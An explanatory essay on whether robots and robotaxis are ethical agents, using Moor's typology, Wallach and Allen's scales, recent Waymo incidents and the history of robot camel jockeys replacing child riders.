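# Robots and Autonomous Vehicles as Ethical Agents

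## What does it mean to call a robot or a car an ethical agent?

In the broadest sense, an ethical agent is anything whose actions can be morally assessed. Adult humans are the standard example. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers and engineers have also applied the term to machines, but they disagree about what it means when applied this way. Some mean only that a machine's actions help or harm people. Others mean that the machine considers ethics when it selects an action, and a few ask whether a machine could ever be accountable for its actions.

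In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) describes robots as physical machines that take in the world through sensors and exert force on it through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel. Most of the robots discussed here are not human-shaped. An autonomous vehicle, which does all the driving itself at least within set conditions, is a robot by this description, and so is a robotaxi, an autonomous vehicle that carries paying passengers.

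### A robotaxi at a crossing

One Friday morning in late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street in San Francisco with her father. A Waymo robotaxi that had been waiting at a stop sign was starting into the intersection. According to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), the father rushed forward with the girl's stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. He believes his daughter could easily have died. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected both pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

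Suppose that Waymo is right. The outcome was good because the car touched nobody, but the same would have been true if a flat battery had stopped it. The design also looks ethically significant. Engineers gave the car sensors that can detect a small child and a display that tells pedestrians when it is yielding, which the father remembered seeing. Those choices reflect the engineers' concern for pedestrians, not the car's. That leaves the moment when the software selected stopping over continuing. Whether this was an ethical decision depends on what the software was computing. It may have treated the girl as someone whose injury matters, or only as an obstacle at a certain distance, and an observer at the crosswalk could not have told which.

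If the father is right, this was a near miss, the design may be flawed, and the selection may have been bad. Either account is consistent with a car standing still 13 feet from a child.

### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Philosophers usually explain agency by contrasting what an agent does with what merely happens to a thing. A shopping cart that rolls downhill into a crosswalk is not acting. Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations of Responsible AI*, give interactivity as the minimal condition, meaning that the agent and its environment act on each other. They also require some autonomy, which is the ability to operate without a human at the controls, and some intelligence, which is the ability to reason about the domain the agent works in. Both come in degrees. A spider walking across a table is near the bottom of this range, and a self-conscious adult is at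 the top. A robotaxi, which alters the traffic around it and computes its own path, falls somewhere between.

One objection is that the designers are the real agents. Voeneky and colleagues respond with the example of game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which beat some of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's programmers wrote its procedures but could not have anticipated every move, and it plays far better than they do. Unpredictability alone is weak evidence of agency, since dice are unpredictable too. The stronger point is that AlphaGo, unlike dice, has procedures for choosing among moves. Even so, this shows only that the designers did not choose the move, and they may still be responsible for it.

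A moral agent is one that can act with reference to right and wrong. Voeneky and colleagues use an account, going back to David Hume, in which a reason for acting combines a belief with a pro-attitude, an attitude in favour of something that is not yet the case. For example, a driver brakes because she believes a child is lying ahead and wants the child to stay unhurt. A moral agent acts on moral reasons of this kind. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner runs over a ladybird in its path without any moral consideration, but researchers have tried to give a prototype an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. Both machines are agents in a modest sense, but only the prototype is a candidate for moral agency. Whether a machine can have beliefs and wants at all is a separate dispute.

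A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. According to Müller, agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters. An animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices is a patient but not an agent, and a two-year-old is close to that position. Philosophers normally assume that every moral agent is also a patient. Machines challenge this assumption. Someone who kicks a robotaxi may wrong its owner, but few people would say that the kick wrongs the car, even if it drives well.

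### Cause, blame and liability

Causing harm is different from being morally responsible or legally liable for it. Someone is morally responsible for harm if it is appropriate to blame them for it, and legally liable if they owe compensation or face a penalty under the law. The three are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same person, but when a machine causes harm, they can apply to different parties.

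Maxwell mentions that in August 2026 an empty Waymo in Denver stopped suddenly in the middle of the street and triggered a chain-reaction crash involving three human-driven vehicles. Police found the Waymo not at fault and cited one of the human drivers for following too closely, although the robotaxi's stop was plainly among the causes.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a collision in Santa Monica, California. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car near her school and crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. A Waymo with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph, in a zone with a 25 mph limit. It braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. The agency was still determining the "probable cause", a finding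 that is meant to help prevent similar crashes and would not settle whether anyone deserves blame. If 17 mph was too fast beside a line of cars outside a school, the fault lies with whoever designed the car to drive that way.

Voeneky and colleagues hold that present machines bear no moral responsibility, because it requires free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts that are about things. The philosopher James Moor suggests in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that people could hold such robots "causally responsible" for what they do, and then repair or reprogram them. This stretches the word "responsible" a good deal, since it means only tracing a fault to a machine and fixing it. Müller points out that existing practice already divides responsibility: the maker answers for a car's technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities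 for the roads. A robotaxi has no driver, so the driver's share has to go somewhere else.

### Ethics for machines and ethics about machines

Machine ethics is about how machines themselves should behave, while the ethics of making and using machines is about what people should do. Müller treats machines as subjects in the first field and as objects in the second. Whether a robotaxi should yield to someone with one foot off the curb is a question about the machine's conduct. The street where the girl fell is a city-designated "Slow Street" that pedestrians and cyclists use heavily, and whether Waymo should run robotaxis there at all is a question for the company and the city.

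Müller warns against concluding that machines need an ethics of their own just because they act in ethically relevant ways. The warning is fair. A badly built bridge can kill people, so engineers have duties, but bridges do not need an ethics. A robotaxi differs from a bridge because it selects what to do as events unfold, so the case for machine ethics has to rest on that selection, not on the harm alone.

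The word "autonomous" can cause a similar confusion because it has two meanings. In engineering, autonomy is the ability to operate without real-time human control. Müller calls this notion relative and gradual, meaning that a system is autonomous to some degree and with respect to some kind of human control. After the Santa Monica collision, for instance, a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the curb. In philosophy, autonomy means self-government and is a basis for responsibility and personhood. A machine can be highly autonomous in the engineering sense without raising any question of responsibility.

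SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, rejects "autonomous" as a misnomer, partly because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Obedience to commands is a good reason to reject the word, but running on algorithms is a weaker one. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor have regarded human thought as a kind of computation too, and on that view running on algorithms does not by itself rule out self-government. "Autonomous vehicle" remains the popular name, but it uses "autonomous" only in the engineering sense.

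### How sensor data becomes movement

A driving system "decides" to stop through a process that can be broken into three steps. In its summary of a 2025 talk about Waymo's technology, the conference organiser AI Engineer lists them as perception, which establishes the current state of the world; prediction, which forecasts future states; and planning, which chooses turns, acceleration and steering. The vehicle then acts, the scene changes, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

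The car must first perceive what is around it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that part of the company's model combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a set of objects with meanings attached. At the crossing, these would include a small pedestrian, low to the ground, with an adult nearby. The model learns from data how to represent each object, so no engineer wrote down in full what the car should notice about a child. Programmers could instead specify by hand what to record, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that such a list tends to keep useless details and drop crucial ones.

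A car's prediction of what a pedestrian will do can carry ethical weight, even though prediction looks like a purely factual matter. Ionescu (2024) reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos going by without stopping as he tried to cross his street in San Francisco at a marked crosswalk. In some of his trials he took a single step off the curb and waited. Waymo answered, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, and might not stop if the cars beside them do not yield. Fowler countered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. For Waymo, then, a forecast of what the person will do helps determine whether the car should yield, while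 Fowler thinks the law already requires it to, whatever the forecast.

In planning, the system selects a movement. Many AI systems do this with a goal function, which scores how useful each possible state of the world would be. Voeneky and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose score is the cleanliness of a work surface minus a penalty for the robot's actions. The robot picks the actions that bring the highest score or, when the results are uncertain, the highest expected score. Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties based on somebody's view of good driving.

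According to Waymo, a separate layer of onboard software checks the path this process produces before the car follows it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a company executive said one reason for such caution is that even the best and largest AI models still hallucinate, that is, produce confident errors.

No step in this loop requires the software to represent anything as right or wrong. Accurate position estimates and a heavy penalty for collisions could be enough to make a car stop for a fallen toddler. The loop does allow for such a representation, though. For example, a planner could score possible movements partly by how they spread risk among the people nearby. Whether a given machine does this depends on its software.

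### What the human still does

Cars differ in how much of the driving they do themselves. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels based on what the system does and what it leaves to a person.

| Level | Name | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human does all the driving. The car may give warnings or intervene for a moment in an emergency. |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system handles either steering or speed. The human does the rest. |
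| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system handles both steering and speed. The human watches the road and supervises. |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system does all the driving within set conditions. The human must take over on request. |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system does all the driving within set conditions and deals with its own failures. |
| 5 | Full driving automation | As Level 4, on any road where a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. |

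At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, a human still has to watch for a fallen child. From Level 3 up, the system does this. At Level 4, a human no longer needs to stand by, because the vehicle can bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. Waymo describes its robotaxis as Level 4. Their passengers choose the destination but do none of the driving.

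People can easily read too much into the levels. A manufacturer assigns a level to express what it designed the system to do, and no test can conclusively confirm that the level is correct. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the role of taking over on request. SAE International denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2. The roles it assigns are technical and have no bearing on who is legally liable. A level also does not show whether the software gives any weight to ethical considerations.

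### Why sort machines into kinds?

Whether a robotaxi is a moral agent depends almost entirely on how strictly the term is defined. Müller observes that weak versions of machine ethics risk counting a machine as "having an ethics" on grounds that nobody would normally think sufficient, while strong versions may describe a class that currently has no members. If that class is empty, a strong definition does not distinguish a robotaxi from a digital watch.

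The best-known typology of ethical agents is Moor's, which ranges from machines whose actions merely have good or bad effects to beings like adult humans. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) notes that a single machine can be of more than one kind, and that the difference between having ethical considerations built in and reasoning with them may sometimes be only a matter of degree. He adds that a robot might make some ethical decisions well in some situations and do badly in others.

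Wandmacher (2016) argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. If so, the lower categories of Moor's scheme contain only tools, but those tools still differ from one another. A car that stops because its battery died, a car that stops because its engineers put pedestrians first, and a car whose software weighs the risk to a child against other considerations will fail in different ways, and each failure calls for a different remedy.

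## What kinds of ethical agent have been distinguished?

Moor set out four kinds of ethical agent in a 2006 article, *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, and restated them in essays of 2007 and 2009. Philosophers and roboticists still start from his list when they classify a machine. In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's bioethics centre, and the philosopher Colin Allen offer the main alternative, which rates machines on two scales instead of sorting them into kinds. Both schemes are short and loosely worded, and later authors have filled in the details differently, so the same robot can be classified differently depending on the version used.

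### Moor's four kinds

An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. Moor's examples include a digital watch that encourages its owner to be on time for appointments and the robots that have replaced child jockeys in Qatar's camel races. The watch qualifies because of its effect, not its internal workings, so the same watch forgotten in a drawer would not qualify. Any robot is potentially an ethical impact agent because it could help or harm someone.

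An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Aircraft, for example, carry devices that warn pilots when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision path. Cash machines must give out the right amount of money. They also check that the account holds enough and often limit daily withdrawals. Moor calls these responses "designed reflexes" and describes the result as a kind of built-in virtue that comes from hardware or programming rather than from habit, as it would in a person. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, add that such a machine behaves ethically "without an explicit representation of ethical principles", so a cash machine doesn't need to represent honesty or theft.

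An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. In 2009, Moor considered sophisticated machines of this kind futuristic, so his examples come from fiction. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories consult three laws before acting. They may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; they must obey humans, unless that would break the first law; and they must protect themselves, unless that would break either of the others. If someone orders a robot to hurt a bystander, obedience conflicts with avoiding harm, and the robot must refuse because the first law ranks higher. Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, similarly cannot kill a human even on command.

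Moor considers Asimov's laws a poor system of ethics. A robot that followed the first law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing injuries, or might keep blocking its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk. He still classes Asimov's robots as explicit ethical agents. The category describes how a machine makes decisions, regardless of whether those decisions are good.

Full ethical agents also make ethical judgments about a wide variety of situations, and can often justify them. Unlike the other kinds, they have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example. Moor leaves open whether a robot could ever be a full ethical agent. He advises researchers to work on explicit ethical agents, because he thinks full agency is too ambitious a goal for now and stopping at implicit agents would be too modest.

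### Acting according to ethics and acting from it

Moor says that explicit agents, unlike the simpler kinds, act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast between acting from duty and acting in conformity with duty. In his example, a shopkeeper does what duty requires by charging every customer the same fair price, but does so because honesty is good for business. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is in a similar position, except that it has no motive at all.

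The comparison with Kant is limited because he was concerned with beings that have inclinations and can overcome them, and a planner has no temptation to resist. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who wrote the chapter on artificial moral agents in the volume edited by Voeneky and colleagues, therefore places explicit agents somewhere between the shopkeeper and the person who acts from duty. On her reading, Moor requires only that the machine can recognise morally relevant features as such and respond to them in ways that fit the situation.

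Moor explains acting from ethics using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People do this, for example, when they say that a word processor thinks they have misspelled a word. Similarly, someone could predict an explicit ethical robot's behaviour from its "belief" in certain principles, its understanding of the facts and its "desire" to do the right thing. Moor says that people can take this stance for purely practical reasons, without assuming that the machine really believes anything.

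That makes the requirement quite weak, and Moor weakened it further in 2007, when he wrote that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. By that wording, a machine with no stored principles could qualify on its behaviour alone. Moor left the phrase out of the 2009 essay without saying why. The omission matters for robotaxis because a car that learned to keep well away from children might act as if it had a principle about children even though nobody could find one in its software.

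### Bad agents, mixed agents and borderline cases

The word "ethical" in these names does not mean "good". Moor describes an unethical counterpart for each of the two simpler kinds. His unethical impact agent is a program with the millennium bug. It stored years as two digits, so it treated 2001 (01) as earlier than 1999 (99). If it checked the expiry dates of medicines, it would have worked properly for years and then started rejecting fresh stock. Moor calls it "the Goodman agent" after Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who invented "grue", a colour word whose application depends on a date. The program was an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterwards, with no change to its code.

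A spam zombie, a computer that a virus has configured to send junk email to large numbers of people, is the unethical counterpart of the implicit ethical agent. Moor says that it has a built-in vice. Misselhorn adds a slot machine designed to take as much of people's time and money as possible. The slot machine's manufacturer is at fault for its vice, whereas the zombie was an ordinary computer until someone else corrupted it. A machine's design therefore includes any changes later made to its software, which is relevant to any robot or car that receives updates.

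Moor gives no unethical counterpart for explicit agents, but one is easy to construct. A delivery robot could represent the interests of everyone on the pavement but be instructed to give no weight to people who are not customers. It would reason about ethical considerations and reach bad conclusions from a bad principle.

One machine can also be of several kinds at once. A robotaxi is an ethical impact agent when it gets a patient to hospital or blocks a fire engine, and an implicit ethical agent because engineers designed it to brake for pedestrians. It is usually most useful to identify the highest kind a machine qualifies for.

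The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents may not be sharp. In 2007 Moor contrasted implicit agents, which respond automatically to "fixed situations", with explicit agents, which adapt general principles to various kinds of situation, but he allowed that the difference may in some cases be only one of degree. For example, engineers might start with a robot that stops for any object within a fixed distance, then give it a wider margin for people than for traffic cones, and a wider one still for children. They might then add a rule for cases where keeping clear of a child means passing closer to a cyclist. The finished robot balances one person's risk against another's, which the original did not, but no single addition obviously turned it from an implicit agent into an explicit one.

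Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, replaces fixed kinds with a continuum from amoral to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move gradually as they acquire greater capacities. This avoids arguments about borderline cases. But Moor's list is useful because each kind identifies a different thing to look for in a machine (effects, safety features, ethical reasoning, or a mind), and the continuum loses this.

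Moor never says which kind of ethical agent autonomous cars are. In both essays he mentions them only when replying to what he considers probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, that computers lack common sense and cope badly with open, unpredictable environments. He replies that robots are improving, and cites autonomous cars that can travel on most roads, across open deserts and through mountain tunnels. The 2009 version adds city streets, possibly because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held a race for driverless vehicles through a mock town between the two essays. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but it is evidence about navigation. A car could cross a desert without being able to recognise an ethical consideration, so Moor's remarks can't be cited as a classification of robotaxis.

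### Wallach and Allen's two scales

Wallach and Allen rate a technology by its autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality*, an article written with Wallach's help, describes autonomy as what the technology can do and sensitivity as the inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has some of both because it senses temperature and can turn on a furnace or fan.

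The thermostat is a slightly misleading example, because temperature is not an ethical matter. A thermostat in the home of a frail 90-year-old responds to the same thing as one in an empty warehouse. A system is ethically sensitive only if it responds to something that bears on right and wrong, such as whether a person is in danger or has refused help.

A system can be high in autonomy and low in ethical sensitivity, or the reverse, which a single scale like Moor's cannot show. Misselhorn contrasts an aircraft autopilot with MedEthEx, a computer program for teaching medical ethics. The autopilot has a great deal of autonomy and little or no ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx is highly sensitive to ethical considerations but has almost no autonomy, because it does not treat patients. A device that warns a driver about a pedestrian and one that applies the brakes are both implicit ethical agents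 in Moor's classification, although the second has considerably more autonomy.

Wallach and Allen distinguish three stages as the two properties increase. The lowest is operational morality, where the ethical significance of what a machine does lies entirely with the humans who design and use it. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Wallach explained that designers of such machines more or less know the contexts they will operate in, and can work out the challenges beforehand and program the responses directly. The next stage is functional morality, where the machine itself can assess and respond to ethical challenges. The highest is full moral agency, which Wallach tries to play down as speculative.

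A care robot shows the difference between operational and functional morality. Suppose it brings an elderly patient her medicine and she refuses to take it. The designers can anticipate this, and may program the robot to offer the pills again after half an hour and then call a nurse. This is operational morality, because the designers make the ethical judgment about how far to press her. A robot with functional morality would itself have to assess the refusal, perhaps by considering how dangerous a missed dose would be and whether the patient seems to understand what she is refusing.

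Accounts usually separate one stage from the next by how well designers can predict what a machine will do or encounter. According to Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, machines will need functional morality once engineers can no longer predict how they will behave with new inputs. Wallach similarly writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that a robot will need some method of explicitly evaluating courses of action if it is likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate. A robotaxi constantly meets situations that nobody listed in advance, so by this test it needs functional morality, but this doesn't show that it has any.

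Wallach and Allen's own placements are not entirely consistent. They credit the autopilot with some degree of functional morality despite its low sensitivity. But Yale Scientific, writing when Google was testing self-driving cars in Nevada, reports Wallach's view that even the most advanced machines of the day had only operational morality, and in the later Carnegie Council talk he still called operational morality "basically what we have today". A robotaxi clearly has functional morality if a lot of autonomy is enough for it. But if the machine must also assess ethical challenges, the autopilot does not qualify. The second reading fits the definition better.

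Misselhorn separates functional morality from moral agency. In her taxonomy, Moor's impact and implicit agents both have operational morality and are not really agents, because their moral qualities come entirely from their designers and users. The autopilot and MedEthEx have functional morality, but this does not by itself make them agents either. To be a functional moral agent, a machine must act on moral reasons, using internal states that function as beliefs and desires. Full moral agents also have consciousness and free will. Her taxonomy allows for a machine that is highly autonomous but does not act on moral reasons, which may well describe many robots.

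### Five machines in both schemes

Some of the placements below, such as those of the hammer and the care robot, follow examples in the sources. The rest come from applying the definitions.

| Machine | Moor's kind | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Wallach and Allen's stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Impact agent at most | None | None | Operational morality at most |
| Thermostat | Impact agent; implicit if it has a minimum setting to protect occupants | Very low | None; it senses only temperature | Operational morality |
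| Robot vacuum cleaner | Impact agent; implicit if it has safety features | Moderate, within one home | None in ordinary models | Operational morality |
| Care robot with programmed responses to refusal | Implicit agent | Limited | Limited to situations the designers foresaw | Operational morality |
| Robotaxi | Implicit agent; explicit if its software weighs ethical considerations | High, within set conditions | Uncertain; it detects people, but perhaps only as obstacles | Operational morality; functional if it assesses ethical challenges itself, or if autonomy alone is enough |

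Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that a robot vacuum cleaner is good only relative to its purpose. One that leaves the floor spotless is a good vacuum cleaner, but that is not evidence of ethical sensitivity. The prototype with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account could move up in both schemes, to explicit agent and to a modest functional morality, even though it might clean less well.

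Watching a robotaxi from the outside is not enough to place it in the table. Anyone can see its autonomy as it drives, but its sensitivity depends on what its software does after detecting a pedestrian. A care robot's place in the table could also change with its software. If the software weighed the patient's wishes against her health, the robot would be an explicit agent with functional morality, even if it looked the same and brought the same pills.

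### How later authors redraw the lines

Writers who use Moor's typology often treat its meaning as settled, but give examples that do not match his. In the Carnegie Council talk, for example, Wallach recalled only implicit and explicit agents. He used the camel jockeys to illustrate the implicit kind, which he described as having an ethical impact even though ethics was not necessarily their concern. This merges Moor's two lower categories, so a robotaxi with carefully designed safeguards would count as the same kind of agent as one with none, even though passengers would care about the difference.

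Writers define the ethical impact agent in several ways. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), counts all machines as ethical impact agents and gives the example of a knife, which can chop food or kill. A knife performs no actions of its own, so it fits Moor's definition poorly and strengthens the complaint that an impact agent is no agent at all. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, use the example of an assembly-line robot that replaces a worker. They write that the robot does nothing ethical or unethical by acting, but that the worker has to find another job. Taken strictly, their version would cover a robotaxi's effect on taxi drivers' livelihoods but not its running someone over, although Moor's definition plainly includes direct harm.

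Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, also depart from Moor by defining ethical impact agents as systems that do no significant reasoning but that people deploy for ethical reasons, such as fitness trackers that may improve their users' health. Moor's definition applies whether or not anyone intended the consequences. Dennis and Fisher's excludes the Goodman agent, and it excludes the assembly-line robot unless the factory installed it for an ethical reason, such as sparing workers a dangerous task. These differences affect how simple robots are classified but matter little for a robotaxi, which has enough built-in safety to qualify as an implicit agent anyway.

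Winfield also stretches the implicit category to include the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal, because someone designed it to be hard to misuse. Unlike the knife, Moor's own examples all check something (the altitude, the other plane, the bank balance) and respond to it. If a harmless shape is enough, then a human-driven car with a bumper that softens the blow to a pedestrian's legs is an implicit ethical agent too. Winfield is closer to Moor on robots. He holds that most are merely impact agents, and that those designed to stop automatically when a person walks in front of them are implicit ones.

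Moor, Winfield, and Dennis and Fisher disagree about what a full ethical agent has that others lack. Moor names consciousness, intentionality and free will. Winfield emphasises being able to account for one's choices, although Moor thought that people could ask explicit agents for justifications too, and recommended this as the best way to test them. Dennis and Fisher require the capacity to decide one's own criteria for right and wrong. A machine might conceivably meet their condition without being conscious, so their definition leaves the category more open to machines than Moor's does. None of them classes an existing robot or car as a full ethical agent. Winfield warns that the step from impact to implicit agents is small, the step to explicit agents is much bigger, and the step from there to full agents is "a huge gulf".

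For cars, the most important disagreement is over the line between implicit and explicit agents. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes autonomous vehicles as implicit because their moral behaviour is hard-coded as safety constraints and does not come from deliberation about values. Tolmeijer and colleagues, by contrast, count a machine as explicit if normative premises can be found directly in its programming or reasoning. Suppose engineers program a car with the rule that it must yield to anyone in a crosswalk. Czyszczoń would class the car as implicit because the rule is a hard-coded constraint. But a rule about what the car must do is a normative premise in a fairly ordinary sense, so the same car seems to be explicit under Tolmeijer and colleagues' wording.

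Winfield's classification of his own laboratory robot raises the same difficulty. Its programmers hard-coded its harm-minimisation rules, and he concedes that it is compelled to follow them and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. He still calls it an explicit ethical agent, because it simulates each possible next action, evaluates the consequences and applies its rules to choose one. A robotaxi also forecasts what will happen and compares possible movements, with a penalty for collisions. If simulating consequences and preferring the less harmful option amounts to reasoning about ethics, the robotaxi has a good claim to be an explicit agent too. Yet it also resembles Winfield's example of an implicit agent, a robot that detects a person and stops.

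Dennis and Fisher set a stricter requirement, that an explicitly ethical system must consider questions of right and wrong when making decisions. A planner that minimises collisions without distinguishing a child from a parked van would not meet it, however far ahead it planned. The stricter requirement is better because, without it, a chess program that could cause harm by winning would come close to counting as reasoning about ethics simply because it looks ahead.

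Czyszczoń's phrase "hard-coded" also fits current cars only in part. The software that checks a Waymo's chosen path may well be the kind of constraint Czyszczoń has in mind, but what the trained part of the system learned about pedestrians is not written down as a rule. More broadly, Czyszczoń criticizes Moor's typology as one-dimensional and proposes rating AI systems by complexity, autonomy and predictability. Those ratings might help a regulator decide how closely to supervise a robotaxi, but they would not settle whether it is an implicit or an explicit agent, since a complex, autonomous and unpredictable car may still give no weight to anyone's interests.

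## How can a machine that never reasons about ethics be an ethical agent?

A machine can be what Moor calls an ethical impact agent through its effects alone. His main example is the robot jockey used in Gulf camel racing. In 2007 he wrote that using these robots in Qatar reduces "the need for slave boys to ride the camels". In 2009 he referred instead to the exploitation of children. He gives the example one sentence in each essay and doesn't describe the robots or report what happened to the boys.

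### From child jockeys to robots

Camels run faster under light riders, so as the prizes in Gulf racing grew, owners used smaller and smaller jockeys. By the early 1990s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory*, jockeys of five and six were normal. Many came from countries such as Sudan, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and traffickers had bought or kidnapped some of them. UN News' *UN Children's Fund helps repatriate underage camel jockeys to Bangladesh* reports that child jockeys in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were aged 4 to 15. Trainers starved the children before races to keep their weight down, and most got no schooling and little or no pay.

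In 2002 engineers at the Qatar Science Club began building a replacement out of cordless drills, battery packs and used car remotes. The first robot was heavy, fell off the camel's hump and melted in the heat. It could not distinguish one remote control's signal from another's, so camels collided. The Qataris then brought in a Swiss company, K-Team, and a new model was riding by 2004. Later models weighed under seven pounds. In Dubai, LAist found a shop selling a version for about $500. It was a power drill with a riding crop in place of the bit, and a button on a key chain set it spinning.

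The robot jockeys, Moor's best-known example of ethical impact agents, were still racing in Qatar in December 2025, according to Gulf Times' *Robot jockeys take the reins at Qatar's camel racing season*. People drive alongside the track and use a remote control to swing the whip, pull the reins and shout encouragement through a built-in speaker. A human decides on every stroke, so the robots have almost none of the autonomy that Voeneky and colleagues require of an agent.

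### What happened to the children

The UAE banned child jockeys in 2005 and agreed with UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, to send them home. By March 2006, 1,076 had been returned, according to official figures. Anti-Slavery International's *Child camel jockey programme extended* (2007) calls this far below the government's earlier estimate. UN News' *UN helps child camel jockeys from United Arab Emirates reintegrate* (2006) reports that in December 2006 the UAE set aside another $9 million for former jockeys who had left before the agreement.

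Accounts conflict about how the former jockeys fared. Paula Boddington's *Case study* (University of Oxford, 2017) collects press and campaign reports on the subject. One human rights group counted about 3,000 former jockeys as missing, while UNICEF's Dubai office said the vast majority had gone back to their families. Some of those families had sold their sons, and a few reportedly resented getting them back.

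The evidence on injuries is better. *Prevention of Child Camel Jockey Injuries* (Abu-Zidan, Hefny and Branicki, 2012) covers every patient admitted to a hospital in Al-Ain, UAE, with a camel-riding injury between 2002 and 2009. Of the 54 patients, 13 were children, 12 of them jockeys, and all 13 were hurt before the ban. Camel riding continued after the ban, since 29 of the 41 adults were injured after it, but none of the adults was a jockey.

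The three researchers call this possibly one of the few cases in which legislation has completely prevented a type of child injury. That claim is too strong for a study of one hospital. Boddington points out that once child racing was illegal, people had a reason to keep injured children away from doctors. On February 9, 2010, about six weeks after the study period ended, campaigners photographed children racing at the Sweihan track in Abu Dhabi. Anti-Slavery International's *Ten year olds forced to risk lives racing camels in UAE* (2010) reports that police watched twelve such races in one day and that ambulance staff confirmed several children had been hurt. The organisation had evidence of child jockeys at only this event in the country, so the ban had clearly reduced child racing a great deal but had not ended it.

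Robot jockeys can also race beside children without replacing them. Organisers of an Egyptian festival tried out about 20 robots alongside dozens of child jockeys and said they planned to phase the children out within a year, according to Euronews' *Watch robot jockeys race against child riders in camel race* (2019).

It is hard to say how much credit the robots deserve, because the law, foreign pressure and the robots all arrived at about the same time. Abu-Zidan and colleagues credit the law and treat the robots as the substitute that accompanied it. Money probably mattered too. The president of Qatar's racing committee told The Christian Science Monitor that a robot cost less than feeding and clothing a boy and paying off his father. International Labour Organization reports collected in CRIN's *QATAR* also describe robots as better value for owners. The law forbade child jockeys, and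 the robots plausibly removed much of the incentive to break it.

### Three sources of impact

Moor defines an ethical impact agent by the consequences of its *actions*, but the benefit in his example doesn't come from anything the robot does. The robot whips a camel. The child is better off because the saddle is occupied, and a sandbag would have served him equally well if camels would run under one. (They would not run without riders, Boddington reports, so the first robots had to look somewhat human.)

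The robot's own actions mostly affect the camel. One former child jockey who had become a trainer said approvingly that robots "can hit harder". Reports on injuries to the animals conflict.

The benefit Moor had in mind comes from what the robot replaces. This kind of impact depends on who would otherwise have ridden the camel, which nobody can learn by examining the robot.

People also decide how the machine is used. Operators choose how often it whips the camel. Some robots reportedly now deliver electric shocks, which serves the owners' wish to win. An owner can use robots to comply with the law, or put robots on some camels and child jockeys on others.

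Each of these calls for a different remedy. A softer whip would help the camel but not the boys, who would benefit from better tracing of missing children whatever the robot was like. The same goes for a robotaxi. It may hit or avoid someone, it replaces another way of making the trip, and a company decides which streets to send it down. An engineer can work directly only on whether it hits someone.

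### The kettle objection

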